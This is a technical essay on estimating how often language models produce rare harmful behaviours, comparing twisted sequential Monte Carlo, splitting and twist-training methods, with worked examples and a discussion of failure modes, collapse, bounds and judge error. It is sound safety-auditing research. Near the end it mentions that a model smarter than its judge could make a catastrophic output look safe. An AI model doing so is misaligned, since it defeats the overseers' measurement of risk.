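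In the two-token example, the optimal twist is 0.0001 for A and 0.1 for B. The twist-induced proposal multiplies these by the model's probabilities for the tokens, 0.99 and 0.01, which gives B a probability of 91 per cent after normalisation. The first weight is 0.001099 for either token. The second token is drawn only from those that complete the event, and its weight is 1. Every particle therefore has a total weight of 0.001099, which is exactly $p(S)$, so one particle is enough. Direct sampling needs about 910 draws for each hit. The tokens must still be sampled at random, because always taking the one with the largest product would give B every time and miss the nine per cent of hits that begin with A.

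*Auto-Encoding Sequential Monte Carlo* (2017) proves that this exactness holds if and only if the intermediate targets match the distribution of prefixes among hits and the proposal matches the distribution of the next token among hits.

The proposal needs a twist value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Running a separate network on 100,000 extended prefixes would be impractical, so Zhao and colleagues use a network that outputs all these values at once, just as a language model outputs all its token probabilities at once. The last token is harder because $\phi$ may come from a separate classifier that can only grade one finished response at a time. They therefore draw the last token with an approximate twist $\psi_T$ and multiply the weight by $\phi/\psi_T$ for the response drawn. If the algorithm resamples only every few tokens, the one-token proposal is no longer optimal.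 The optimal proposal would require a sum over every possible continuation up to the next resampling, which is usually infeasible.

A simpler option is to keep the base model as the proposal and use the twist only for resampling. The prefix value is then no longer the best twist. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), a tutorial, makes clear that its optimality assumes the best proposal as well. The two-token example shows how much this can matter. For large $N$, standard formulas give these relative variances:

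| First token and second token drawn from | Twist used for resampling | Share of particles with A after resampling | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None (direct sampling) | 99% | $909/N$ |
| Base model | $V$ | 9% | $991/N$ |
| Base model | $\sqrt{V}$ | 76% | $222/N$ |
| Twist-induced proposal | $V$ | 9% | 0 |

With the base model as proposal, resampling by $V$ is slightly worse than direct sampling. It leaves few particles with A. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hit, and the rare run with a hit gives a huge estimate. Resampling by $\sqrt{V}$ keeps more of these particles and gives each a smaller weight. This agrees with the rule of Liu and colleagues for the weighted ensemble, which allocates particles in proportion to probability times the standard deviation of the next value. Before the last token, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{V(1-V)}$, or about $\sqrt{V}$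 when $V$ is small.

The example is extreme because nearly all the uncertainty is in the final token. In a long response, the value may climb gradually, and repeated resampling can favor the partial responses whose value is rising. Even so, when Zhao and colleagues sampled toxic stories, they needed far more particles with the base model as the proposal than with the twist-induced proposal.

### Splitting as a special case

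The version of splitting that restores the population to $N$ after each level is a form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo in which each step runs from one level to the next instead of from one token to the next. The proposal is the base model, and the twist is 1 if the path has reached the current level and 0 otherwise. Survivors therefore have weight 1 and all other particles have weight 0, so the average weight at level $i$ is the surviving fraction $N_i/N$. Resampling draws from the survivors with equal probability, and the product of the average weights across levels is the splitting estimate. Johansen, and Hodgson and colleagues, both describe splitting this way.

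A twist of zero is safe only for prefixes that cannot lead to a hit without first reaching the level. Splitting meets this condition by letting each particle run until it reaches the level or ends. A threshold applied at a fixed token does not meet it. For example, giving a twist of zero to every prefix that scores below 1 at token 12 would exclude late risers, such as Liu and colleagues' donkey story, from every run, and the average estimate would be too low. A smooth twist that gave these prefixes a small positive value would only increase the variance.

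Smooth twists can also distinguish particles that splitting treats as equal. In Lagnoux and Lezaud's example of a badly chosen level, an accurate twist would give each particle in the more promising group a hundred times the weight of a particle in the other group.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo's greatest advantage over splitting comes from its proposal. Suppose that nearly all hits begin with a token that the base model produces once in a million responses. With 1,000 particles, splitting has about one chance in 1,000 of producing that token, however good its score. With an accurate twist, the twist-induced proposal selects it almost every time. However, twisted sequential Monte Carlo requires a trained twist and access to the base model's token probabilities, which splitting does not need.

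### Setting the twist too low

The same power to change the odds can steer the sampler away from real hits. In the two-token example, suppose the twist for A is $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, while the twist for B is correct and the second step remains ideal. The proposal now picks A with probability

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 0.1} \approx 0.00099,$$

or about once in 1,000 samples. The first weight is 0.001001 for both tokens. At the second step, the weight is 1 after B and 100 after A, which makes up for the twist that was a hundred times too low. The total weights are therefore 0.001001 for B and 0.1001 for A, and their average under the proposal is still exactly 0.001099.

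With 100 samples and no resampling, about nine runs in ten never visit A, and each of these gives an estimate of 0.001001, which is nine per cent too low. Most of the others visit A once and give about 0.00199, which is 81 per cent too high. A single run is unlikely to come close to the true value, although the average over many runs is correct. Resampling after the first token would not help the runs that miss A, because it can only copy prefixes that have already been sampled.

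The user cannot tell from the typical run that anything is wrong. All 100 weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 100 and the estimated variance is zero. The examples all begin with B, which is also misleading. Zhao and colleagues derive bounds that can help check a run, but the upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target.

Guarniero and colleagues give a formula for the variance that shows what such mistakes cost. Translated to this setting, with the twist-induced proposal and resampling at every step, it is

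$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}(S))}{p(S)^2} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[\psi_t]}{p(S)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_S}\!\left[\frac{V}{\psi_t}\right] - 1\right)$$

for large $N$. The first expectation is over the base model's responses and the second is over real hits. A twist that is too low for some prefixes makes $V/\psi_t$ large there, at a cost that depends on how many real hits pass through them. A twist that is too high for common but unpromising prefixes increases $\mathbb{E}_p[\psi_t]$ instead.

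For the twist that undervalues A, the sum is 8.03, which gives a relative error of 28 per cent with 100 samples. If the twist for A is a hundred times too high, at 0.01, the formula gives the same 28 per cent, but the runs look different because the proposal now picks A about 91 per cent of the time. These samples have tiny weights, and the roughly nine in 100 that begin with B carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size is around 11, so the user can see that the estimate is rough and draw more samples.

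Judged by variance alone, even the twist that undervalues A is 113 times as efficient as direct sampling, and most auditors would accept its typical error of nine per cent. The error is small only because A accounts for so few of the hits. If the twist were correct for A but gave B a value of $10^{-6}$, 99 runs in 100 would never reach B. Those runs would give an estimate of 0.000099, one-eleventh of the true value, and their 100 weights would again be equal.

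## Learning a twist when the behaviour is almost never seen

Nobody can calculate the prefix value $V$, so a network must learn to approximate it from examples. Zhao and colleagues train their network by contrastive twist learning. This method compares the prefixes of real hits with the prefixes that the current twist favours, and adjusts the twist until the two groups have the same distribution. When the behaviour is very rare, there are hardly any real hits to compare.

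### The contrastive loss

For prefixes of $t$ tokens, the current twist defines the distribution

$$\pi_t(y_{1:t}) = \frac{p(y_{1:t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y_{1:t}} p(y_{1:t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t}).$$

With an exact twist, this would be the distribution of prefixes among real hits, $p_S(y_{1:t})$. The loss adds up the divergences between the two at every length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(y_{1:t}) \,\|\, \pi_t(y_{1:t})\big)$$

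Only two parts of each term depend on the twist: the average of $-\log \psi_t$ over real hits, and $\log Z_t$. The gradient of $\log Z_t$ is the average of $\nabla \log \psi_t$ over $\pi_t$, so the direction that reduces the loss fastest is

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{p_S}\big[\nabla \log \psi_t\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[\nabla \log \psi_t\big] \Big).$$

The first average raises the twist on prefixes of real hits (the positive samples), and the second lowers it on prefixes drawn from the current twisted model (the negative samples).

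In the two-token example from the previous section, 91 per cent of hits begin with B, but only one per cent of the base model's responses do. If the twist starts at 1 for both tokens, the push on $\log \psi$ is $0.91 - 0.01 = 0.90$ for B and $0.09 - 0.99 = -0.90$ for A. The pushes shrink as the twisted model produces B more often, and reach zero when the twist for B is 1,000 times the twist for A, which is the correct ratio. Training doesn't determine the absolute size of the twist, but the estimate doesn't depend on it.

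Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it penalises a twist for giving real hits too little weight. They hoped this would make the sampler less likely to discard good prefixes because of mistakes at early tokens. The loss averages the logarithm of the ratio $p_S(y_{1:t})/\pi_t(y_{1:t})$, whereas the variance formula of Guarniero and colleagues averages the ratio itself. A few badly undervalued prefixes can therefore ruin the estimate while adding little to the loss.

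### Where the samples come from

Negative samples are easy to get because none of the responses has to show the behaviour. The algorithm draws responses from a proposal $q$, such as the base model or the twist-induced proposal, and weights each prefix by $p(y_{1:t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})/q(y_{1:t})$. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 across the batch.

Positive samples must represent the behaviour posterior. Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples but takes $1/p(S)$ draws on average for each one. When that is too slow, Zhao and colleagues use approximate samples, which can come from the same draws as the negatives. Each finished response gets the weight $p(y)\,\phi(y)/q(y)$, again rescaled, and all its prefixes share that weight. The positive weights therefore depend on the finished response's grade, unlike the negative weights, which depend only on the current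 twist.

The network can be small. Xun and colleagues freeze the base model and pass its last hidden state to a feed-forward network, which outputs $\log \psi$ for every possible next token. The sampler adds these values to the model's logits.

### Alternatives from reinforcement learning and classification

Zhao and colleagues compared their loss with three other ways to train a twist.

| Method | What the network is trained to do | Samples it needs |
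|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | Match each prefix's twist to the average twist one token later | Responses from any distribution |
| SIXO | Distinguish prefixes of hits from prefixes of ordinary responses | Hits and base-model responses |
| FUDGE | Predict whether the base model will turn a prefix into a hit | Base-model completions |

Soft Q-learning comes from a branch of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its output and penalises it for departing from the base model. If $\phi(y) = e^{\beta h(y)}$, the logarithm of the optimal twist, divided by $\beta$, is the best total of future reward and penalty that the model can expect from a prefix. The method minimises the squared error in the recursion for $V$, on a logarithmic scale:

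$$\Big(\log \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{1:t})\,\psi_{t+1}(y_{1:t}, v) - \log \psi_t(y_{1:t})\Big)^2$$

At the last token, the loss compares $\log \psi_T$ with $\log \phi$ instead. Information about the ending enters only at that token and must propagate back to earlier tokens through the recursion. For a yes-or-no event, $\phi$ also needs a small positive floor for misses, since the logarithm of zero is negative infinity.

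SIXO's classifier converges on $V/p(S)$, which works as well as $V$ because the constant $p(S)$ cancels. FUDGE learns $V$ directly, but its loss changes little when the twist is wrong about rare events. If the twist for A in the two-token example is a hundred times too low, FUDGE's average loss rises by only about 0.0004, because it averages over ordinary responses, almost all of which are misses regardless of the twist. The same error raises the contrastive loss for the first token by 0.32, nearly a thousand times as much, because that loss averages over hits. Training with the contrastive loss therefore requires finding hits first.

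The comparison also included two methods that fine-tune a copy of the model as the proposal and use no twist. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises the forward divergence from the target to the proposal, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) minimises the reverse divergence.

### The 2024 experiments

The first test used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to continue the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". A story counted as a hit if a classifier gave it more than a 99 per cent chance of being toxic. Finding one hit by direct sampling could take hundreds of thousands of stories.

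Zhao and colleagues judge each sampler by the lower and upper bounds it gives on $\log p(S)$. The lower bound is the average of $\log \hat{p}(S)$ over ordinary runs, which is never too high because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. For the upper bound, they include one exact hit among the particles, keep at least one copy of it at every resampling, and let the other particles evolve as usual. The average log estimate is then never too low. The gap between the bounds is also an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the distribution of the run's samples and the target.

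Planting a hit can reveal a failure that does not show up in ordinary runs. With the twist that undervalues A a hundredfold, a typical run of 100 samples without resampling gives an estimate of 0.00100. Planting a hit that begins with A raises the estimate to about 0.00199, which is a clear warning. But 91 per cent of exact hits begin with B, and planting one of those leaves the estimate almost unchanged, so a check with only one or two exact hits can easily miss the problem.

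In the toxic-story test, direct sampling generally found no hits with the numbers of particles tested. Resampling with the learned twist made the upper and lower bounds converge given enough particles, even though every token came from the base model. Sampling from the twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and adding resampling to it neither helped nor hurt.

The main comparison used smoother targets. One weighted stories by the classifier's probability of toxicity, and a similar target was used for one-star reviews, which GPT2-Medium wrote from the opening "I bought this". In a third task, infilling, TinyStories wrote 15 tokens to lead into a given ten-token continuation, and results were averaged over 2,000 continuations. The table gives the forward divergence, which measures coverage, followed by the reverse divergence, which measures realism. Both compare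 the target with the distribution of single draws from the proposal.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.07 / 1.11 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 8.87 / 23.93 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.42 / 1.52 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 14.96 / 31.35 |
| SIXO | 1.98 / 1.71 | 0.59 / 0.73 | 7.43 / 20.34 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 / 3.24 | 0.77 / 1.01 | 19.85 / 60.93 |
| DPG | 1.12 / 1.09 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 4.90 / 13.27 |
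| PPO | 1.32 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 1.04 | 14.07 / 19.37 |

Contrastive learning had the best coverage on the first two tasks, though its lead over DPG on toxic stories was small. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, only about three draws are needed at a forward divergence of 1.07. But the smoother toxic-story target was not very rare. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) used the same story model, opening and type of target, and found that rejection sampling accepts about one story in a hundred. The table is therefore weak evidence about events with a probability of one in a million.

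DPG did clearly best on infilling. Its average forward divergence of 4.90 corresponds to about 130 draws, compared with 7,000 for contrastive learning. Every method that learns from positive samples had exact ones for this task, because when the base model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the posterior given the last ten. DPG could use these samples directly, while contrastive learning still had to approximate its negative samples. PPO, which learns only from its own output, covered the target poorly.

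In infilling, any continuation can serve as the condition, so every response is a valid example for some task. This doesn't help with a rare behaviour because the condition is always the same, such as "the response is toxic", and the researcher has to discard every response that doesn't meet it, which is rejection sampling.

Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not. Xun and colleagues object that the comparison between contrastive learning and fine-tuning on exact samples was uneven, because contrastive learning received a classifier probability for each response. In their own benchmark, contrastive learning receives only yes-or-no labels.

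### The shortage of hits

Training a twist requires examples of the hits it is supposed to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes learning to score prefixes as a difficult rare-event problem in itself, because almost all the data are misses.

Suppose $p(S) = 10^{-6}$ and training uses batches of 100 responses. Training that starts from the base model takes about 10,000 batches on average to produce its first hit. Until then, all the positive weights are zero and cannot be normalised to sum to 1. Xun and colleagues keep the calculation defined by giving each miss a weight factor of $10^{-16}$ instead of zero. In a batch without hits, the "positive" samples then represent the base model. If the twist is still constant, the positive and negative weights are identical and the update is zero. If the twist has learned something from an earlier hit, a batch without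 hits pulls it back towards a constant.

Once hits start to arrive, a slightly better twist can give a proposal that finds more hits, which improve the twist further. But the first few hits strongly influence what the twist learns. Rescaling gives a lone hit in a batch nearly all the positive weight, even if it is unrepresentative.

In the two-token example, there is a 39 per cent chance that the first ten hits from the base model all begin with B. A twist trained only on these hits never receives a positive sample that begins with A, while the negative samples keep lowering A's twist value. Training then produces the undervalued twist of the previous section, with the same equal weights and misleadingly high effective sample size. The forward divergence was meant to prevent this, but it can only penalise a twist for neglecting hits that appear among the positive samples.

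A graded signal helps when examples of the behaviour are scarce. If $\phi$ is a classifier's probability, a mildly unpleasant story gets more positive weight than a pleasant one, so the twist can start learning before sampling produces a seriously toxic story. Zhao and colleagues therefore used this smoother target for most of their toxic-story comparisons. But somebody has to design such a signal for each behaviour, as Xun and colleagues point out.

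### Distilling the guided model into a new base

Kim and colleagues address the shortage of examples by repeatedly replacing the model that the twist corrects. They make the toxic-story target harsher by raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power, so that $\phi(y) = \Pr(\text{toxic} \mid y)^{10}$. Rejection sampling then accepts only about one in 1,700 stories. The accepted stories have an average toxicity of 0.91, compared with 0.38 for the milder target and 0.01 for ordinary stories.

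Their method works in generations.

1. Train a twist for the original model, $p^{(0)}$, by contrastive learning.
2. Run twisted sequential Monte Carlo with the current model and twist to collect a set of stories.
3. Fine-tune the model to make these stories more probable, which gives the next model, $p^{(m)}$.
4. Train a new twist for $p^{(m)}$, and repeat from step 2.

Distillation means training a model on another sampler's output. With each round, the new model produces toxic stories more often than the last, so there are more positive samples to train its twist.

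The new model's own probabilities no longer describe the original model, so the weights have to refer back to $p^{(0)}$. Kim and colleagues do this by replacing $\phi$ with an effective potential:

$$\phi^{(m)}(y) = \frac{p^{(0)}(y)\,\phi(y)}{p^{(m)}(y)}$$

Since $p^{(m)}(y)\,\phi^{(m)}(y) = p^{(0)}(y)\,\phi(y)$, the target stays the same in every generation. A response drawn from a proposal $q$ gets the positive weight

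$$\frac{p^{(m)}(y)\,\phi^{(m)}(y)}{q(y)} = \frac{p^{(0)}(y)\,\phi(y)}{q(y)},$$

from which the new model has disappeared. A user who wants the original frequency must also use $\phi^{(m)}$ in the last weight of the sampling run.

Without this correction, the target would drift. If the first distillation were perfect, $p^{(1)}$ would be proportional to $p^{(0)}\phi$, and applying $\phi$ again would give a target proportional to $p^{(0)}\phi^2$, so each generation would exaggerate the toxicity further. For a yes-or-no event, $\phi^2 = \phi$, so perfect distillation would leave the target unchanged, but any errors in the distilled model would carry over into the next target.

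With this correction, a perfectly distilled model would make $\phi^{(m)}$ constant, so a constant twist would be optimal and there would be nothing left to learn. If distillation is imperfect, $\phi^{(m)}$ on a hit is a ratio of two response probabilities, even for a yes-or-no event. This ratio may vary widely from hit to hit, so the new twist has to predict it as well as whether the event will occur.

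Kim and colleagues trained with 100 particles and tested with 50. Over two rounds of distillation, the stories came closer to the target in toxicity and in diversity (measured by embedding similarity). They also did better on the combination of the two than stories from models fine-tuned directly with DPO and GRPO. Later rounds needed fewer particles to reach a given toxicity.

Coverage improved much less. The forward divergence from the target to the twist-induced proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round and to 7.02 in the second. By the sample-size rule, these divergences correspond to about 2,900, 1,130 and 1,110 draws.

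The rejection-sampling results give an upper bound on the original model's forward divergence, which equals $\log(1/Z)$ plus the average of $\log \phi$ over target stories. An acceptance rate of 0.06 per cent makes the first term about 7.4, and an average toxicity of 0.91 makes the second $-0.9$ or lower. The divergence is therefore at most about 6.6, lower than that of any of the three proposals. The guided samplers produced toxic stories far more often, but single draws from them covered the target no better than draws from the original model. That may be good enough for collecting examples, but it is a serious weakness for estimating a probability.

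Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the small size of the twist network. They used a simple multilayer perceptron because the sampler evaluates the twist at every token. A larger network might learn a better twist, but each run would take more compute.

### Training through progressively rarer events

An idea from splitting offers another way to get positive samples, which is to begin with an event common enough to observe. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, August 2026) takes this approach. According to Xun and colleagues, the method uses a classifier score as a curriculum, with contrastive learning that targets samples with higher and higher scores.

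Splitting could make the twist learnable by supplying positive samples at each level. Suppose six levels divide an event of probability $10^{-6}$ into steps of probability one tenth. With an exact twist for one level, the sampler draws from the base distribution conditioned on reaching that level, and one in ten of these responses also reaches the next. A batch of 100 then contains about ten positive samples for learning the next twist. Sampling directly from the base model would take about ten million responses to get ten positives for the final event. Real twists are not exact, so importance weights have to correct the proportions at each stage.

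Ordinary splitting carries progress from one level to the next by copying prefixes, whereas a curriculum carries it through the trained network. The classifier also doesn't have to detect danger in the first few words, because contrastive learning scores only finished responses and applies the result to all their prefixes. The donkey story in the weighted ensemble experiments scored poorly until late, so splitting by a classifier score would have trouble with it. A twist could learn from finished stories like it that such openings are promising.

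As with any positive twist, errors in the curriculum do not bias the final estimate, provided training ends before the estimating run begins. But the training also takes computation. Liu and colleagues count this extra learning as a drawback of proposal-based methods, and their weighted ensemble avoids it.

The curriculum also depends on a good score, as splitting does. In Lagnoux and Lezaud's example of a badly chosen level, a twist would learn mostly from the large group that rarely goes on to the event. If a small training set left out the small group that produces most of the hits, the twist would make those responses less likely to be sampled. In splitting, losing that group affects only one run. With a trained twist, the same omission affects every run that uses it, so repeated estimates can agree closely and still be too low.

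## Where splitting and twisted sequential Monte Carlo fail

Both methods depend on an early sign that a response is heading for the event, which splitting gets from the score and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gets from the twist. Some behaviours give no such sign, and others give a misleading one, often without the run's results revealing the problem.

### Behaviours with no halfway point

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives the example of an agent whose tool calls, taken together, delete important data. It is clear whether a run deleted the data, but no obvious number measures how close a harmless run came to doing so. An auditor could score each run 1 if the data are gone and 0 otherwise, but then every miss ties at 0. Adaptive splitting drops all the misses in the first round and returns the fraction of hits, which is the same estimate that direct sampling gives.

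The prefix value would be a perfect score even here, but calculating it would already give $p(S)$, and a network needs hits to learn to approximate it.

A rougher score may be good enough. *Iterative Unalignment* suggests rewarding a condition that the behaviour requires. If an agent can destroy the data only by gaining elevated permissions and then issuing a delete command, the search can favour runs that issue the command, even though many of them will lack the permissions. The paper proposes this for training an altered model, but splitting can also use required steps as its levels, with the agent first asking for the permissions, then getting them, and then issuing the command.

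Each level's condition must be necessary for the failure. Suppose the first level requires the agent to obtain special permissions, but the agent sometimes finds an unprotected copy of the data and deletes it without them. Strict splitting drops those runs at the first level, so the estimate is too low on average. A level that lets through too many harmless runs only wastes computation. The designer therefore has to know every route to the failure in advance, but an audit is most useful for finding routes that nobody thought of.

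### Many hits from one ancestor

Suppose a run ends with 1,000 equally weighted hits, of which 900 descend from one early prefix and 100 from another. The effective sample size is 1,000, but the run has really found only two ways to reach the event. A better summary adds up the final weight of each family, $F_j$, and applies the same formula to the families:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j F_j\right)^2}{\sum_j F_j^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900^2 + 100^2} \approx 1.2$$

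Resampling causes this loss of variety even when it works as intended. If the algorithm draws each new particle's parent independently and in proportion to weight, two new particles have the same parent with probability $1/n_e$, where $n_e$ is the effective sample size before resampling. If later weights are independent of ancestry, two particles still have separate ancestors after $t$ resamplings with probability $(1-1/n_e)^t$. With $n_e = 100$, this probability is 90 per cent after ten resamplings and 13 per cent after 200, the number needed to resample after every token of a 200-token output. In practice, promising prefixes tend to have promising descendants, so particles usually come to share an ancestor sooner than this.

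The *Iterative Unalignment* paper reports a case in which collapse eliminated the benefit of the search. In each event, a particular rare token appeared somewhere in the response, with probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$. The researchers scored each prefix by generating 20 two-token continuations and averaging the log-probability that the model gave to the target token along the way, and they used this score only for resampling. Over ten events, the method averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of direct sampling, and the particles had crowded onto a few high-scoring prefixes. A trained twist might have done better, since this score was based on only the next two tokens.

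*Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports collapse in mathematical reasoning too. Its particles are partial solutions, and its target distribution favours solutions that the model itself considers probable. The method solved 80.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems. The lowest effective sample size during a run, as a fraction of the number of particles, strongly predicted which problems it would fail. This does not prove that collapse caused the failures, because hard problems may cause both collapse and wrong answers. Collapse also matters less in mathematical reasoning, where one correct solution is enough, than in estimating $p(S)$, where the particles have to represent every common kind of hit.

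The choice of resampling scheme made little difference in those experiments, so a better scheme probably won't solve the problem. Resampling less often helps, and so does preserving unusual prefixes in separate bins, as the weighted ensemble does. One can also replace one run of 1,000 particles with ten independent runs of 100. The average of the ten estimates is still unbiased, and no family can spread beyond its own run, but each small run is more likely to lose all its promising particles.

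To check for collapse, the user can give every particle a label at some early token, pass the label on to its copies, and count the distinct labels among the final hits. The check is worth repeating at several points in the response, because hits that share only their first three words and continue with 200 independently written tokens are nearly separate examples, while hits that differ only in their last five tokens are not. The count doesn't cover families that the run never sampled.

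### Estimates that are usually too low

As the two-token example showed, an unbiased estimator can give too low an estimate in nearly every run. The error is hard to detect from only a few runs.

The usual measure of accuracy, relative mean squared error, can even favor underestimates. It averages $(\hat{p}/p - 1)^2$ over repeated runs. An underestimate contributes at most 1 to this average before dividing by the number of runs, while an estimate ten times too high contributes 81 and one a hundred times too high contributes 9,801. For an event of probability $10^{-9}$, a program that always printed zero would have a relative mean squared error of 1, while direct sampling with 128 draws has one of about 7.8 million, because of the very rare runs that contain a hit.

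In one test in *Iterative Unalignment*, the estimates for the token "TheNitrome", which appears in fewer than one response in a hundred million, were the most scattered of any token's and mostly well below the truth. Yet the same token showed the largest improvement over direct sampling when measured by squared error. The paper therefore uses the 95th percentile of $|\log_{10}(\hat{p}/p)|$ and counts an estimate of zero as an infinite error. A value of 1 means that 95 per cent of runs give an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth.

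That measure requires the true probability, which an auditor of a real behaviour does not have. The auditor can still repeat the run, but agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If only one run in 100 finds a particular route to the behaviour, ten runs will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Even when ten estimates match, up to about a quarter of all runs could still give a different result, at 95 per cent confidence. Runs that share a twist also tend to miss the same routes, so some of the repeats should use a twist retrained from scratch.

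Repeated runs give a lower limit on $p(S)$. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed $c\,p(S)$ with probability at most $1/c$, because otherwise its average would exceed $p(S)$. The chance that five independent runs all do so is at most $1/c^5$, which is about 5 per cent when $c = 1.82$. An auditor can therefore divide the smallest of five estimates by 1.82 and say with 95 per cent confidence that the behaviour is at least this common. No similar argument gives an upper limit, which safety decisions usually depend on.

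Diagnostics made for Markov chains have the same weakness. *Iterative Unalignment* tested Dorman and colleagues' method on GPT-2 Small, using ten chains and 128,000 responses per event. For three events with probabilities between $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, the method found no hits and returned an estimate of zero. The paper warns that chains can miss an event entirely and still pass the Gelman–Rubin test, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each. This can happen when all the chains stay in the same harmless region, because their results then agree closely.

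A more demanding test uses an event whose probability is available by another route. For the event that a token $v$ appears somewhere in the response, the user can generate ordinary responses and add up the probability that the model gave to $v$ at each position until $v$ first appears:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\;\mathbf{1}[v \notin y_{1:t-1}]$$

The average of this sum is exactly $p(S)$, and every response contributes to it, even if the model never picks $v$. With 1,024,000 responses, the researchers measured a probability of $4.0 \times 10^{-9}$ with an error of 0.74 per cent. Counting hits in the same responses would almost certainly have given zero. A sampler that fails on such tokens should not be used on harder behaviours. If it passes, the code is probably correct, but the score for another behaviour may still be poor.

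### Bounds from above and below

The upper and lower bounds of Zhao and colleagues, which come from runs with and without a planted exact hit, address the missing upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log \hat{p}(S)\big] \;\le\; \log p(S) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}\big[\log \hat{p}(S)\big]$$

Planting works because it multiplies the probability of each possible run by $\hat{p}(S)/p(S)$, where $\hat{p}(S)$ is the estimate that run returns. Runs with very large estimates, which ordinary repetition almost never produces, therefore turn up much more often.

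For example, suppose $p(S) = 10^{-6}$ and each run of direct sampling takes 10,000 draws. Most ordinary runs have no hits and return zero, whose logarithm is negative infinity, so the lower bound is useless. A planted run nearly always has exactly one hit and returns $10^{-4}$. The two bounds therefore place the probability only between zero and about one in 10,000. A good sampler might instead give log bounds of $-14.1$ and $-13.5$, which would place the probability between $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

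The upper bound needs at least one exact hit, usually from rejection sampling, so the check is most useful when an auditor can get a few hits but not the hundred or so needed for an accurate count. For an event of probability $10^{-9}$, an auditor usually cannot get even one. Hits from the sampler under test cannot be used instead, because they come only from regions it already reaches. A failure recorded in deployment might work if the same prompt and settings produced it and if it would have been recorded even had it been less striking.

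Both bounds are averages, so a few runs can only estimate them. One or two planted hits can miss a neglected route, as in the two-token example.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

If a judge recognises a fraction $r$ of the true failures and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of everything else, the rate at which it flags responses is

$$r\,p(S) + f\,\big(1 - p(S)\big),$$

where $S$ is now the true behaviour. Suppose that the true rate is $10^{-6}$, the judge catches every failure, and its false-positive rate is $10^{-5}$. It then flags $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ of responses, and 91 per cent of these are harmless. More computation does not help, because a perfect sampler would converge on a number eleven times too high. If the developer then eliminated the behaviour completely, the measured rate would fall by only nine per cent.

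Even establishing that a judge is good enough is difficult. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that its false-positive rate is below $10^{-7}$ would require about 30 million responses known to be harmless, and the judge would have to classify every one as harmless. Precise reference probabilities for very rare events defined by a judge also require a prohibitive amount of computation, as *Iterative Unalignment* notes. The paper tests its method mainly on the appearance of particular tokens, which a simple program can detect without error.

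A search guided by the judge will favor outputs that the judge scores too high. If the judge's score sets the levels, text that merely sounds alarming passes them, while a calmly worded harmful answer may be dropped. A twist has a similar problem, because about 91 of every 100 positive training examples are false positives. It mainly learns to recognize the judge's errors and may undervalue the real failures.

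Anyone who reads the hits will notice that most are harmless. To correct the estimate, people or a stronger model can regrade the hits and set the weight of the false ones to zero. With 100 independent, equally weighted hits, of which nine are real, the corrected estimate is $0.09 \times 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, or about $10^{-6}$, with a relative error of 32 per cent from the regrading. Grading 100 hits carefully is practical, but hits from one ancestor may all contain the same mistake, so they have to come from many families.

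Asking the same judge twice helps only if its errors are random. Two independent votes would reduce a false-positive rate of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$. But a judge that misreads a particular kind of text will misread it again, and a guided search tends to find that kind of text.

Regrading cannot recover failures that the first judge missed, so the first judge should flag responses readily and the second should be strict. But flagging readily produces more false positives to regrade. At a false-positive rate of $10^{-3}$, only about one flagged response in 1,000 is a real failure, so collecting 100 real failures means regrading about 100,000 responses. Even a judge that flags readily can miss failures. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Competing with sampling* that a model smarter than its judge could find ways to make a catastrophic output look safe.

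### Agents that change their surroundings

Copying text is quick. The sampler that Wang and colleagues built for mathematics problems rearranges the model's cache of stored results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process each copied prefix again. A faithful copy of an agent's run must also reproduce the files the agent has edited, its database entries and its open browser sessions. An evaluator can save and restore the state of an isolated virtual machine, but not that of a live website or a person answering emails.

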